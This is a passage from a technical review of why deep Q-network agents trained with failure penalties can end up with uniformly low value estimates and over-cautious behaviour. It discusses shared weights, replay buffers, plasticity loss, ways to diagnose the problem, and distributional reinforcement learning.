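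Mani and colleagues also argue that the low values discouraged further exploration. Under the usual ε-greedy rule, the overall level of the values can't have this effect. The agent must be staying near the start because turning back has a higher value than going on, even if only slightly. The agent could have learned to avoid water further along, or the difference could be an accident of training in a region where every dry move has nearly the same value.

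### What the added distance contributes

The image already shows the agent, the water and the goal, which is enough to calculate the distance to water. The extra input contains no new information about risk, but it gives the network a useful feature that it would otherwise have to learn.

The distance to water is also useful because it means the same thing on all four islands. If the agent falls into the water on the first island, a network that receives the distance can associate the penalty with being at distance 1, and so learn something about the shores of the other three. A network that receives only images has to learn what those shores have in common. Until it does, an update after a fall may also lower the values of inland cells, because the same weights are used to compute them.

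This is a plausible account of why the distance helped, and it partly supports Mani and colleagues. If the DQN had quickly learned an equally usable feature from the image and the rewards, the distance input would have been redundant. The large difference in behaviour suggests that it hadn't learned one, at least not before it stopped exploring.

But any compact description of the agent's position might have made learning easier, so the comparison does not show that the benefit depended on information about danger. One could test this by giving a third DQN its distance to the goal and a fourth its row and column. If these agents also reached the goal and separated the shore from the interior, the original DQN would have had more trouble reading the image than learning about risk. Mani and colleagues report no such test.

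They don't report examining the network's hidden features in the gridworld either. They write that the agent without the distance fails to learn accurate internal representations of safety, but their evidence is its Q-values and behaviour, which don't show what the hidden features encode. Their model of the steps to failure can't show this either, because it is a separate network trained on its own labels.

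### How far the conclusion reaches

Mani and colleagues conclude in the main text that additional information about a state's safety can help an agent overcome the effects of early penalties. The experiment supports this for the DQN they trained. In the caption, they conclude more broadly that reinforcement learning agents are unable to learn good safety representations from reward signals alone. A single agent that got stuck in one small environment can't establish this for reinforcement learning agents in general.

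The claim is also too strong for this environment. If the four islands are no larger than 10 × 10, the limit in the original set of gridworlds, there are at most 400 combinations of island and agent position, so a table for four actions needs at most 1,600 Q-values. Q-learning with such a table converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably. The rewards therefore contain enough information to learn which moves lead into the water. The DQN's failure must come from its network, its exploration or the rest of its training.

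The size of the penalty may be part of the cause. Mani and colleagues call the penalty heavy but do not say how large it was or report results for other penalty sizes on the islands. Large penalties slowed learning in the lava gridworld of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, so a smaller penalty might have let this DQN find the goal before it retreated to the start. If the same network then distinguished the shore from the interior, the problem would be the excessive penalty, and reward alone would have been enough.

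In the paper's nearest test, a simulated robot hand has to turn a pen without dropping it, and constrained policy optimization (CPO) trains it to keep the expected cost of failures below a limit. Mani and colleagues regard lowering this limit as essentially equivalent to penalizing failures more heavily. As they lowered it, the hand dropped the pen less often but became more cautious, and at a limit of 0.01 it learned not to move at all. This resembles the pacing on the island and suggests that the severity of the penalty matters. But a CPO agent doesn't use Q-values to choose its actions, so the test can't show how a DQN's values respond to the penalty.

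It is also unclear how well the successful DQN would handle an unfamiliar island. The image shows which island the agent is on, so an agent could memorize four routes almost as easily as one. Mani and colleagues report no test on a fifth island, where an agent would need to recognize water in a new place.

Rainbow learned from reward to reach the goal and avoid the water on the original island, which is behavioural evidence against the broad claim. Its exploration may have helped. Leike and colleagues trained it for a million steps and gradually lowered its rate of random moves from 100% to 1% over the first 900,000, so it had many chances to reach the goal before it relied on its value estimates. But the two experiments also differ in layout, inputs, rewards and algorithm, so comparing them can't show which difference left the DQN pacing near the start.

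## Why do value estimates fall for safe and risky states alike?

Mani and colleagues attribute the low Q-values of their island agent to early penalties. They did not test this by changing the replay buffer, the network or the training targets one at a time. Several mechanisms could produce the same pattern, and most of the evidence for them comes from other tasks and kinds of agent.

### One estimate for two kinds of state

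With shared weights, a penalty in one cell can also lower the value estimates of cells that look similar. In the extreme case, the network represents safe and risky states identically and gives them all the same value. Suppose half of the transitions it trains on come from safe states, where the agent never fails, and half from risky states, where it fails 20% of the time. The agent never moves between the two groups. Failure gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode, all other rewards are 0, and γ = 0.99.

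With separate estimates, the safe value satisfies $v = 0.99v$, so it is 0. The risky value satisfies

$$v = 0.2 \times (-1) + 0.8 \times 0.99\,v$$

which gives about −0.96. A shared estimate has to fit both kinds of target, and training on squared error moves it to their average:

$$v = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.99\,v) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.2 + 0.792\,v)$$

The solution is −0.1/0.109, or about −0.92.

| Estimate | Safe states | Risky states |
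|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0 | −0.96 |
| Shared, trained on the returns received | −0.48 | −0.48 |
| Shared, trained on bootstrapped targets | −0.92 | −0.92 |

Sharing one estimate between safe and risky states would, on its own, give the average of their correct values, −0.48. Bootstrapping nearly doubles the error for safe states, because the target for a safe transition is 99% of the shared estimate. Safe transitions therefore do little to raise the estimate after each failure lowers it.

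Even if the network later learned to separate the two groups, the safe value would recover slowly. Safe states give no reward, so only discounting moves their value back towards 0. At γ = 0.99, the safe value can shrink by at most 1% between copies of the agent's weights to the target network, so it needs at least 69 copies to halve. At γ = 0.9, it would need at least seven.

Bootstrapping alone can't permanently lower the values of safe states. Tabular Q-learning doesn't spread the low value of stepping into the water to other cells as long as a dry move is available. A DQN also has a separate output for each action, which limits how far the penalty spreads. But water lies on different sides of different cells, so a network that confused the cells would apply some of the penalty to every direction.

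There is good evidence that training on some inputs changes a network's outputs for others. Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, started ten small networks with high outputs and trained them on the same few data points. The trained networks gave very different values away from those points, depending on their initial weights. Mani and colleagues did not measure how much a fall on the island lowered the values of inland moves, so shared weights remain a proposed cause of their result.

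### Early failures in the replay buffer

An untrained agent moves almost at random, so its first episodes are often short and end in the water. A replay buffer gives these episodes extra influence, because the agent has more chances to sample an early transition than a late one. For example, suppose the buffer keeps every transition and the agent samples 32 after each step. By step 100,000, the agent will have drawn the 100th transition about 221 times on average and the 50,000th about 22 times.

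This influence fades as safe experience accumulates. Suppose the agent falls in 100 times during its first 1,000 moves and then paces safely for 100 episodes of 100 moves. Falls now make up 0.9% of the buffer, down from 10%. In the shared-estimate example, this drop would raise the value from −0.92 to −0.48. After 1,000 pacing episodes, the value would be −0.09.

Early failures can therefore keep values low for a long time, but not forever unless the agent keeps falling in or the network stops learning properly from new data. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) studies the second possibility. It defines primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experiences in a way that damages later learning.

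Two of their experiments used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns Q-values together with a separate policy, on a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward for running. In the first, the agent collected 100 transitions and trained on them 100,000 times before resuming normal training, and it had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions. In the second, an agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly. A new agent that started with that agent's replay buffer learned quickly and approached the best possible performance, so the data were good enough and the problem was in the trained network.

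These experiments show that early training can ruin later learning, but the robot received no failure penalties and the researchers did not report low values. Primacy bias may even involve values that are too high. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) cites work by Hussing and colleagues (2024) that attributes the bias to Q-values diverging early in training, when the agent has tried only a narrow range of actions. Primacy bias could explain why an agent fails to correct low values, but it doesn't explain how they became low.

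### Resetting the network

Nikishin and colleagues proposed a simple remedy. They periodically replaced the last layers of the network, or all of it, with new random weights and kept the replay buffer. This raised SAC's average score across a set of control tasks from 501 to 656. It also helped SPR, a value-based agent built on Rainbow, whose score on 26 Atari games rose from 0.38 to 0.48. (Both averages leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs.)

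Mani and colleagues found that a DQN with resets failed significantly more often during training than an ordinary DQN and did not perform significantly better. This result supports their conclusion that resets are dangerous where failures have serious consequences.

The result is less informative about the cause of the low values. If the buffer had contained good data and only the network had been damaged, a reset should have helped, as it did for Nikishin and colleagues. Resets may not have helped because the buffer contained few successful routes to the goal, so each new network learned the same low values from the same data. But a newly reset network also chooses poor actions, which lead to more falls and add more penalties to the buffer. Mani and colleagues do not report how the Q-values changed after a reset, so the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

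They also describe resets as a way to encourage exploration. Nikishin and colleagues found evidence that resets instead help the network learn from rewards the agent has already found. In their task, the agent swings up a pole and earns reward only when it succeeds. Without resets, their image-based agent, DrQ, learned nothing, even though about 2% of the attempts in its buffer had reached the goal. With resets, it learned a nearly optimal policy.

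### Rare goals and narrow exploration

Goal rewards can offset the penalties, but only if the agent reaches the goal often enough. In the shared-estimate example, suppose each safe move has a 1% chance of reaching a goal worth 1 and ending the episode. The correct value for safe states rises to 0.50, but the shared estimate rises only from −0.92 to −0.83. The shared estimate reaches 0 when the agent succeeds as often as it fails.

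Starting values also matter. Common ways of initializing a network produce Q-values near zero. Rashid and colleagues call these values pessimistic when rewards can't be negative, because zero is then the lowest possible return. In their example, a single state has two actions, one worth 0.1 and the other worth 1. A greedy agent first picks one at random. If it picks the worse one, that action's value rises above zero and the agent repeats it forever.

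On the island, zero lies between the penalty for falling in the water and the reward at the goal. Starting the value estimates at zero therefore can't explain why they became low, but it can help explain why the agent paces. An untried move still has a value of zero, so it looks better to the agent than falling in the water but no better than walking back and forth.

Low values and narrow exploration could also reinforce each other. As an agent paces, it keeps training on the same few safe moves, and their values can slowly recover towards zero. The values of moves it has stopped making still depend on the early falls and on what the network generalizes from other cells. If those values are even slightly lower than the values of the safe moves, a greedy agent keeps pacing and never collects the data that would correct them. Mani and colleagues propose a loop of this general kind, but they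 did not test it by changing exploration alone.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* provides a closer test. In its gridworld, a short path to the goal passes through a cell where a guard is sometimes present. Crossing the cell costs 2 without the guard and 20 with it. A longer path always costs 4. The agents had to keep the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes below 5, so the long path was the right choice.

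A risk-averse agent called WCSAC often failed to find the long path, and some runs got stuck without taking either path. A modified agent, ORAC, learned from its data in the same way but explored differently. It favored actions that might bring high reward or low cost under its more optimistic estimates. The table shows how many of each agent's ten training runs found the long path.

| Chance of a guard | WCSAC | ORAC |
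|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 | 10 |
| 10% | 3 | 8 |

Changing only the exploration made success more likely, which is good evidence that conservative exploration can trap an agent in this maze. The researchers suggest that WCSAC stays put because it overestimates the cost of the long path, but they did not test that separately. If more frequent bad experiences were the main cause, WCSAC should have done better when the guard was rarer, but it did worse. However, a rarer guard also lowers the average cost of the short path, and the results table does not separate runs that took the short path from those that got stuck. WCSAC also estimates reward and cost separately, so its behaviour can't show what happens when a DQN combines them in one Q-value.

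### A motionless robot hand

The robot hand that stopped moving at a cost limit of 0.01 raises a similar problem. The hand can drop its pen only once per episode, so this limit allows about one drop in a hundred episodes. Mani and colleagues attribute the result to a lasting bias from early failures. But CPO, the algorithm that trained the hand, tries to meet the limit throughout training, and an unskilled hand that tries to turn the pen may drop it in more than 1% of episodes. Even an agent that estimated its risk perfectly might therefore keep the hand still to meet the limit.

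Mani and colleagues gave CPO an estimate of the chance of failure under its current policy as an extra input, but its performance did not improve. They explain that the part of CPO that predicts future costs already captures this information. If so, an agent can estimate its risk and still behave too conservatively. The cost-limit test shows that strict limits can stop an agent from learning its task, but it does not show that the agent has confused safe states with risky ones.

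### Biased targets and lost plasticity

Some learning algorithms also underestimate values even when no failures occur. Ordinary Q-learning tends to overestimate because it takes the highest of several noisy estimates, which is often too high by chance. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by using one estimator to choose the best next action and another to evaluate it. If errors make the first estimator choose a worse action, the second gives that action's lower value, so the result tends to be too low.

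*On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can keep an agent's value estimate too low. In the paper's example, an agent can stay in one state for a reward of 1.1 per step or move permanently to another for 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, staying is worth 110 and leaving is worth 100. With random errors of up to 1 in each estimate, the first state's estimated value can settle at the correct 110, or at about 101.2 or 100.2. At 100.2, the estimates for the two actions are so close that the agent chooses to stay only 62% of the time, and its frequent mistakes keep the state's estimated value low.

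This effect has been proven in a simplified model of learning with random errors. It probably doesn't explain the island results, because Mani and colleagues say they used DQN, whose original target has the opposite bias. Ren and colleagues leave open whether ordinary Q-learning can also have several such resting points.

A heavy penalty might also damage the network by producing very large targets. If the network's outputs start near zero and the penalty is 1,000, some of them have to change a lot. Bordne and Biedenkapp report that Lyle and colleagues (2024) found that fitting targets with a large offset causes especially severe loss of plasticity, which is a network's ability to keep learning from new data. An agent that loses plasticity this way might learn the early penalties and then fail to learn about the goal.

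Bordne and Biedenkapp measured plasticity by adding random offsets to a network's outputs and calculating the share of the resulting error that the network could remove in a fixed number of training steps. A network that reduced the error from 0.5 to 0.1 would score 0.8. They trained SAC agents on three simulated robots and added noise to the observations and actions. In the two hardest settings they tracked over time, plasticity fell most sharply early in training. On the four-legged robot, most runs that did no better than random play had lost nearly all their plasticity.

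These results make it plausible that an agent could fail to recover from bad early estimates. They don't show that large failure penalties cause the problem, because the experiments varied noise, not penalties. On the four-legged robot with heavy observation noise, the Q-values also became far too high. On the easiest task, a simulated walker, noise left the agents with more plasticity on average.

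The causes of plasticity loss are disputed. *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause as unknown and lists inactive neurons and growing weights among its correlates. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) proposes a unified theory and a remedy that keeps the gradients, the signals that adjust the weights, at a suitable size. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), resets greatly helped large networks with all their connections but gave no benefit to large networks with many connections removed. Whether a DQN recovers may therefore also depend on its architecture.

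### Forgetting danger

A DQN can also make the opposite mistake and give high values to risky states. Lipton and colleagues showed this in a game called Adventure Seeker. A player starts near the middle of a hill and moves left or right in small steps, with some random noise. The reward at each step is the player's height, which increases to the right. If the player goes past either edge, it falls and the episode ends. The best policy is to move right when below a certain height and left when above it.

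The DQN quickly learned to avoid falling, but with further training it began to move right everywhere and fell off again. Once an agent avoids the edge, its new transitions contain no falls, and a limited replay buffer eventually discards the old ones. The network then extrapolates the values near the edge from the rest of the hill, where a higher position always brought more reward, so it can rank the most dangerous positions as the best.

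The same loss of old data would probably affect the island agent differently. It earns no reward for pacing, so the network has no upward trend to extend to the shore. The values might drift back towards zero until a random step into the water brought a new penalty.

Lipton and colleagues propose a remedy called intrinsic fear, which uses their classifier of states that lead to catastrophe. The agent permanently stores the last few states before every catastrophe in a separate danger buffer. It trains the classifier on equal numbers of danger states and safe states, so the training data still includes danger states long after the agent has learned to avoid them. When the agent updates a Q-value, it lowers the target by λ times the predicted probability of catastrophe in the next state. In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs when λ was 40 and the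 last five states before each fall were counted as dangerous.

Lipton and colleagues also tried sampling catastrophic states more often when training an ordinary DQN, but its performance did not improve. This suggests that losing old failures from the data does not fully explain the problem, although they give few details of the test. They think the agent also needs to learn about a wider range of dangerous states. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a warning five steps ahead sometimes came too late to keep the pole from falling, so they extended it to 20 steps.

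Intrinsic fear requires someone to label catastrophes, and it can make an agent avoid useful states near danger. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone, the agent loses at most λε in average reward per step. The guarantee is weak when λ is large. At λ = 40, if the best policy spends 1% of its time in the danger zone, the agent could lose up to 0.4 per step, out of a maximum reward of 1.

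## How can uniformly low values be diagnosed?

Shared weights, early penalties and narrow exploration can all lower an agent's Q-values, and the resulting low values look much the same. To tell the causes apart, a researcher can check whether the values still rank risky states below safe ones, whether they match the returns the agent gets, and what the network's hidden features contain. These checks are easiest in an environment small enough to compute the true values.

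### Level and ranking

Subtracting 5 from every Q-value changes neither an agent's greedy choices nor its ranking of the states. For example, suppose the only reward is −1 for failure, without discounting, so that the correct value of a state is minus its probability of failure. Two agents have learned these values for four states:

| True failure probability | Correct value | Agent A | Agent B |
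|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | −5.1 | −5.0 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | −5.3 | −5.1 |
| 0.6 | −0.6 | −5.6 | −5.0 |

Both agents' values would look uniformly low on a plot. Agent A's values are all exactly 5 too low, but they rank the states perfectly. Agent B gives the most dangerous state the same value as the safest one, yet its average error is about 4.8, so it would score better than agent A on a test of accuracy alone.

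### Measuring separation

A good starting point is to plot the Q-values of all states and actions over the course of training, grouped by the true distance to failure or, where moves can slip, by the true probability of failure. Moves into the water need their own group, because an agent can learn that they are bad without learning anything about the cells nearby. If the groups separate early and merge later, the agent learned the difference and then lost it, as the DQN of Lipton and colleagues did on its hill. A plot of only the final values would miss this, along with temporary jumps in the estimates. Such jumps are common. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) cites a study of 57 Atari games in which most DQN training runs had a spike of more than 10% followed by a recovery.

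Two standard measures each summarize separation in a single number. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the ranking of states from most to least risky agrees with their ranking from lowest to highest value. It is 1 if the rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.26.

The other measure, from the opening section, is the chance that a random risky state has a lower value than a random safe one, with ties counted as half. It is usually called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It requires a cut-off between risky and safe, and the choice of cut-off can change the score a lot. If states with a failure probability of 0.3 or more count as risky, agent A scores 100% and agent B scores 75%. If only the state at 0.6 counts as risky, agent B drops to 33%, worse than guessing.

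On the four islands, these measures should compare cells within one layout. If the goal is further away on one island, all its values may be lower, and ranking cells from all the islands together would make that distance look like risk. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a study of language-model agents, computes AUROC within each task, which avoids mixing hard tasks with bad attempts.

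The comparison should also cover several training runs. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) trained networks to score states for safety using only labels for which of two short clips was safer. Separately trained networks ranked whole trajectories consistently, but the overlap between their top 1% of individual transitions ranged from 39% to 92%, depending on the task and the run. Networks can therefore produce similar overall rankings but differ on the extreme cases, which matter most when assessing danger.

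### The gap between actions

A greedy agent acts on the differences between the Q-values of actions in the same state, so these gaps need a separate check. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and the water −1, with γ = 0.99, and the agent stands on the shore ten steps from the goal. The best move has a Q-value of 0.914, a step back 0.895, and a step into the water −1. An error of 0.02 is enough to make the agent prefer the step back, but the error would have to be about a hundred times as large to make it prefer the water. An agent that paces on dry land may therefore have lost only the small gap between stepping forward and stepping back, and still value the water far below both.

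*Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (Andrews, Dibek and Palyutina, 2020) compared learned Q-values with optimal ones in two small environments. One was FrozenLake, where the agent moves in the chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips to either side. The agent earned reward only at the goal, which had a value of 100, and falling into a hole carried no penalty.

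The DQN still separated the holes from the ice. Its values for the holes lay between −6.9 and 2.8, against a correct value of 0, and every action in every other cell had a value of at least 23.2. In the 11 cells other than the holes and the goal, the highest Q-value was between 0.9 and 5.1 too high, but these values ranked the cells correctly apart from one tie. The lowest was in a cell between two holes, where even the best move ends in a hole a third of the time. This is direct evidence that a value-based agent can learn this kind of ranking from reward alone, although the ranking combines a cell's danger with its distance from the goal.

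The values of individual actions were less reliable. In the cell between the holes, moving down ends in a hole two times out of three.

| Cell between two holes | Correct Q-value | Learned Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Best move (falls 1 time in 3) | 35.5 | 40.6 |
| Down (falls 2 times in 3) | 20.1 | 38.0 |
| Gap | 15.4 | 2.6 |

The agent chose correctly but hardly distinguished a bad risk from a much worse one. Andrews and colleagues attribute a similar error in another cell to the agent rarely taking inferior actions and therefore rarely training on them.

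The paper's other environment was a traffic light with two queues of cars. At every step the agent could keep the light as it was or switch it, and the reward was minus the sum of the squared queue lengths. Low values are correct here because waiting cars make the reward negative at nearly every step. In the sample of states the paper lists, the optimal Q-values lie between about −1,410 and −1,780. The gaps between the actions' values are small because the agent can soon reverse a wrong choice.

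After a million training steps, the DQN still ranked some actions wrongly. In one state, two cars waited at a red light while an empty lane had a green light. Switching the lights was worth −1,472 and continuing was worth −1,490. The agent had learned values of −1,243 for switching and −1,139 for continuing, so it kept the light green for the empty lane.

Andrews and colleagues traced this error to the updates. In that state, the target for continuing was about 10 above the estimate in some samples and about 299 below it in others. Training on the small errors raised the estimate by 0.071 on average, and training on the large ones lowered it by 0.098. An error almost thirty times as large had only about 1.4 times the effect. If a DQN responded to a rare failure penalty in the same way, its values would reflect how often the agent fails but hardly how large the penalty is. They would then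 understate severe risks, which is the opposite of the pattern on the island.

A researcher can also test the ranking of actions by interfering with the agent's choices. In *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions*, Korkmaz made trained agents take their second-ranked action in a growing share of Atari game states. Ordinary agents, trained with Double DQN, lost less of their score than agents trained to withstand small malicious changes to the image. Korkmaz concludes that the ordinary agents had better estimates for non-optimal actions. However, the test measures only whether the second choice is good, not whether its estimated value is accurate. A researcher could test for knowledge of danger by forcing the lowest-ranked action instead. An island agent that knows which moves enter the water should then drown on its first move from any shore cell.

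### Comparing values with returns

A researcher can check whether low values are wrong by comparing them with Monte Carlo returns. The researcher places the agent in a state, makes it take a given action, lets it follow its greedy policy until the episode ends, and averages the discounted returns over repeated runs. One run is enough if neither the moves nor the policy involves chance, but otherwise it may take many. For state A in the opening section, where the agent slips into the water 5% of the time, 100 runs give an average with a standard error of 0.44, and reducing this to 0.1 takes about 1,900 runs.

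*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) made this comparison in 49 Atari games and found that DQN overestimated values in all of them, by varying amounts. Values well below the agent's own returns would therefore be unusual for a DQN.

The choice of episodes can distort a comparison between learned values and returns. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) plots both for single episodes of a Tetris-like game and finds the values too high in short episodes. But short episodes are often unlucky, and a correct value averages over lucky and unlucky continuations, so even perfect values would look too high in episodes selected for ending early. Episodes should therefore be grouped by starting state rather than by outcome.

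Time limits cause another discrepancy. The same paper found that in two Atari games, the agents' values closely matched their returns until the end of the episode, when the values became too high. These episodes stopped at a limit of 18,000 frames while the agents were still playing, so the values probably included rewards that the limit cut off. In the earlier example of pacing at −1 per step, the correct value at the start is about −63 if the training code treats the island's 100-step limit as a real ending, but −100 if it treats the limit as an interruption, as though the agent would pace forever. Rawat notes that most code written before 2022 confuses the two.

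The agent's own returns show only whether its values fit its present policy. In a small environment, one can also compute the optimal values by repeatedly applying the Q-learning target to every state and action until the values stop changing. Comparing the agent's values with the optimal ones shows whether low values come from a poor policy, as they might on the island.

### Why a small training loss proves little

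The Bellman error, or Bellman residual, is the expected difference between a Q-value and its bootstrapped target. It is zero for every state and action only if all the values are correct, so a small loss looks reassuring.

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows why a small Bellman error doesn't mean the values are accurate. If every Q-value is 1 too low, the target is too low by γ, so at γ = 0.99 the Bellman error is only 0.01. If each value is instead off by 1 in a random direction, the average size of the Bellman error is 1. A uniform error is therefore especially hard to see in the loss. However, it appears in full on the last step of an episode, where the target contains no estimate for a next state, so it helps to plot the loss on final steps separately. More generally, an average Bellman error of 1 at γ = 0.99 is compatible with an average value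 error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

Incomplete data make the problem worse. In Rawat's Engine Replacement example, a manager decides at each step whether to keep or replace a bus engine, whose mileage is either low or high. Keeping a low-mileage engine gives a reward of 1 and a 50% chance that the engine becomes high-mileage. Keeping a high-mileage engine gives a reward of 0.2, and replacing any engine gives −0.5. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to replace the engine when its mileage is high, but the data contain no examples of a high-mileage engine being replaced.

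Rawat sets the missing Q-value 10 too high and then calculates the best policy's values that fit the rest of the data. The Bellman residual is zero, apart from rounding, on every observed state-action pair, but the errors in the values range from 7.36 to 9.00.

The same model can produce values that are too low. If the manager uses Q-learning and the untried replacement keeps an initial value of 0, the last column below shows the values that fit the data exactly.

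| Mileage and action | In the data | Correct Q-value | Rawat's example | Q-learning, untried action at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, keep | Yes | 5.34 | 13.53 | 3.45 |
| Low, replace | Yes | 4.31 | 11.67 | 2.61 |
| High, keep | Yes | 4.08 | 13.08 | 2.00 |
| High, replace | No | 4.31 | 14.31 | 0 |

A manager who acts greedily on the values in the last column keeps the worn engine forever and so never collects the missing example. The three trained values are about 2 too low, even though the training loss is zero. They exactly equal the returns of a manager who never replaces a worn engine, so comparing them with Monte Carlo returns would show no error either. The error would show up only by comparing them with the optimal values or by trying to replace the engine.

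This is why the diagnosis should include state visits. The maps by Mani and colleagues show which cells the island agent visited, but in the engine example, the manager knows the state well and an action is missing. One should therefore count visits to each state-action pair, both over all of training and in the current replay buffer. High counts don't guarantee accuracy, since the traffic-light agent had often visited the state in which it kept the wrong light green.

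### Probing the hidden features

Even if the Q-values don't separate risky states from safe ones, the network's hidden features may. To test this, researchers can freeze the network, record its activations in many states, and label each state with its distance to water or its failure probability. They can then train a linear probe to predict these labels from the activations in some of the states and test it on the rest.

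The choice of states is important because an agent that paces between two or three cells supplies almost no examples of the rest of the island. Allchin observes that a probe on the agent's own play mixes up how well the features track the state with how few states the agent visits, and therefore also runs a probe on random play. In a gridworld, one can simply place the agent in every cell.

A probe can also memorize its examples. If an island has at most 100 cells and the last hidden layer has 256 units, as in the Atari network of Mnih and colleagues, a linear probe may be able to fit any labels, even random ones. Allchin guards against this by keeping the test episodes separate from the training episodes. That would not be enough on the island, because the same cells recur in every episode. A stricter test would train the probe on three islands and test it on the fourth.

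The score also needs baselines for comparison. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* repeats its probes with shuffled labels and with random noise in place of the activations, where they should fail, and with a feature that encodes the answer, where they should succeed. For the island, a probe on the same network before training would also be useful, because the image already shows the water and even random weights may pass on some of that information. Only a higher score after training would be evidence that the agent learned the feature from reward.

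Searches found no studies that probe a DQN or a similar value network for danger or distance to hazards. The closest result comes from Haroon and Fleming, who measured which part of the input most affected their network's safety score. In four of five tasks with a speed limit, it was the quantity that defined a violation. In navigation tasks, a map of the average score at each position showed where the hazards were, although the network had never received their positions. But this network learned from direct comparisons of safety, so the result doesn't show that a Q-network would learn the same thing from rewards. It would be easy to run a similar check on a DQN by changing one cell of the image from land to water and recording how each Q-value changes.

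### Telling the cases apart

Together, these checks can distinguish four situations that may look alike on a plot of Q-values.

| Situation | Q-values compared with the agent's own returns | Q-values of risky and safe states | Probe for risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct low values for a poor policy | They match, but are far below the optimal values | Differ wherever the true returns differ | Succeeds |
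| Underestimation | Too low, often by a similar amount everywhere | Still in the right order | Succeeds |
| Separation lost in the output only | Wrong for risky states, safe states or both | Nearly equal, although the true returns differ | Succeeds |
| Separation lost in the features too | Wrong for risky states, safe states or both | Nearly equal, although the true returns differ | No better than on an untrained network |

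When the Q-values separate the states, a linear probe on the last hidden layer should almost always succeed, because each Q-value is a weighted sum of that layer's features. The probe is therefore informative mainly when the Q-values don't separate the states. If the probe fails too, training a network of the same design directly on the risk labels, as Allchin did with hidden states, can test whether the design is the obstacle.

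When moves are reliable, the best action can correctly have the same value in shore and inland cells, so a comparison of risky and safe states should use the values of individual moves.

If the probe succeeds where the Q-values fail, one can confirm the diagnosis by freezing the hidden layers and retraining only the output layer on Monte Carlo returns. If the separation comes back, the features were adequate and the problem was in the output layer or its targets.

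Adding the true risk as an input, as Mani and colleagues did with the distance to water, is a useful control, but it could help in several of the situations, so it doesn't identify which one applies by itself. An agent may also be in different situations in different places, with accurate values along its usual path and no separation in the cells it stopped visiting early in training, so the checks should cover each region of the grid separately.

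## What do distributional agents add?

In the earlier example with a penalty of 10, two actions had the same Q-value of 0.5, although the second failed 4% of the time. A distributional agent estimates how likely each possible return is. If the safe action always earns 0.5, the agent stores only that return. For the other action, it might store a 96% chance of about 0.94 and a 4% chance of −10. The average is still about 0.5, but the agent's estimate now includes the probability of failure.

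### Learning a whole distribution

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, start from an equation that treats the return as a random quantity $Z$:

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} r + \gamma\, Z(s',a')$$

The $D$ means that the two sides have the same distribution. In state A of the opening section, the agent reaches a goal worth 10 with probability 95% and otherwise falls into water worth −10. From a cell one reliable move earlier, with γ = 0.9, its return is 9 with probability 95% and −9 with probability 5%. Discounting moves both outcomes closer to zero but keeps them separate. The Q-value of that move is the average, 8.1, which doesn't show that there are two possible outcomes.

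C51, QR-DQN and IQN all build their training targets from this equation, but they store the distribution differently.

| Agent | Fixed in advance | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| C51 | A grid of possible returns | The probability of each grid point |
| QR-DQN | A set of quantile levels | The return at each level |
| IQN | Nothing, since the level is an input | The return at any requested level |

For each action, C51's network outputs a probability for each of the 51 grid points that give the agent its name. To build a target, the agent takes the distribution for the best action in the next state, multiplies each grid point by γ and adds the reward. The shifted points usually fall between grid points, so a projection step moves their probability back onto the grid. Training then reduces the KL divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the network's output and this target.

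Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, reversed this arrangement. QR-DQN gives $N$ returns equal probability and learns where they lie. Each one estimates a quantile, and for a level τ and an error $u$ (the target minus the estimate) the loss is

$$\rho_\tau(u) = u\,(\tau - \mathbf{1}[u<0])$$

where $\mathbf{1}[u<0]$ is 1 if the target is below the estimate and 0 otherwise. At the 10% level, a target above the estimate pushes it up with weight 0.1, and a target below pushes it down with weight 0.9. The pushes balance when one target in ten falls below the estimate. In practice, QR-DQN often uses a version of this loss that is smooth around zero.

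IQN trains on randomly drawn quantile levels rather than a fixed set. As Guo (2022) describes in *Risk-sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, its network multiplies an encoding of the state by an encoding of the quantile level τ and computes a return for each action from the result. Averaging its outputs for levels between 0 and 0.1 gives an estimate of the CVaR of the worst 10% of outcomes.

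The number of quantiles limits which failures QR-DQN can represent. With five, it estimates the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% levels. In state A, where the agent drowns 5% of the time, all five would be 10, and the estimated mean would be 10 instead of 9. With 100 quantiles, five of them would be −10 and the mean would be correct, but none would reflect a failure with a probability below 0.5%. C51 can store any probability, but its designer has to choose the range of returns in advance.

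### What the grid does to a certain return

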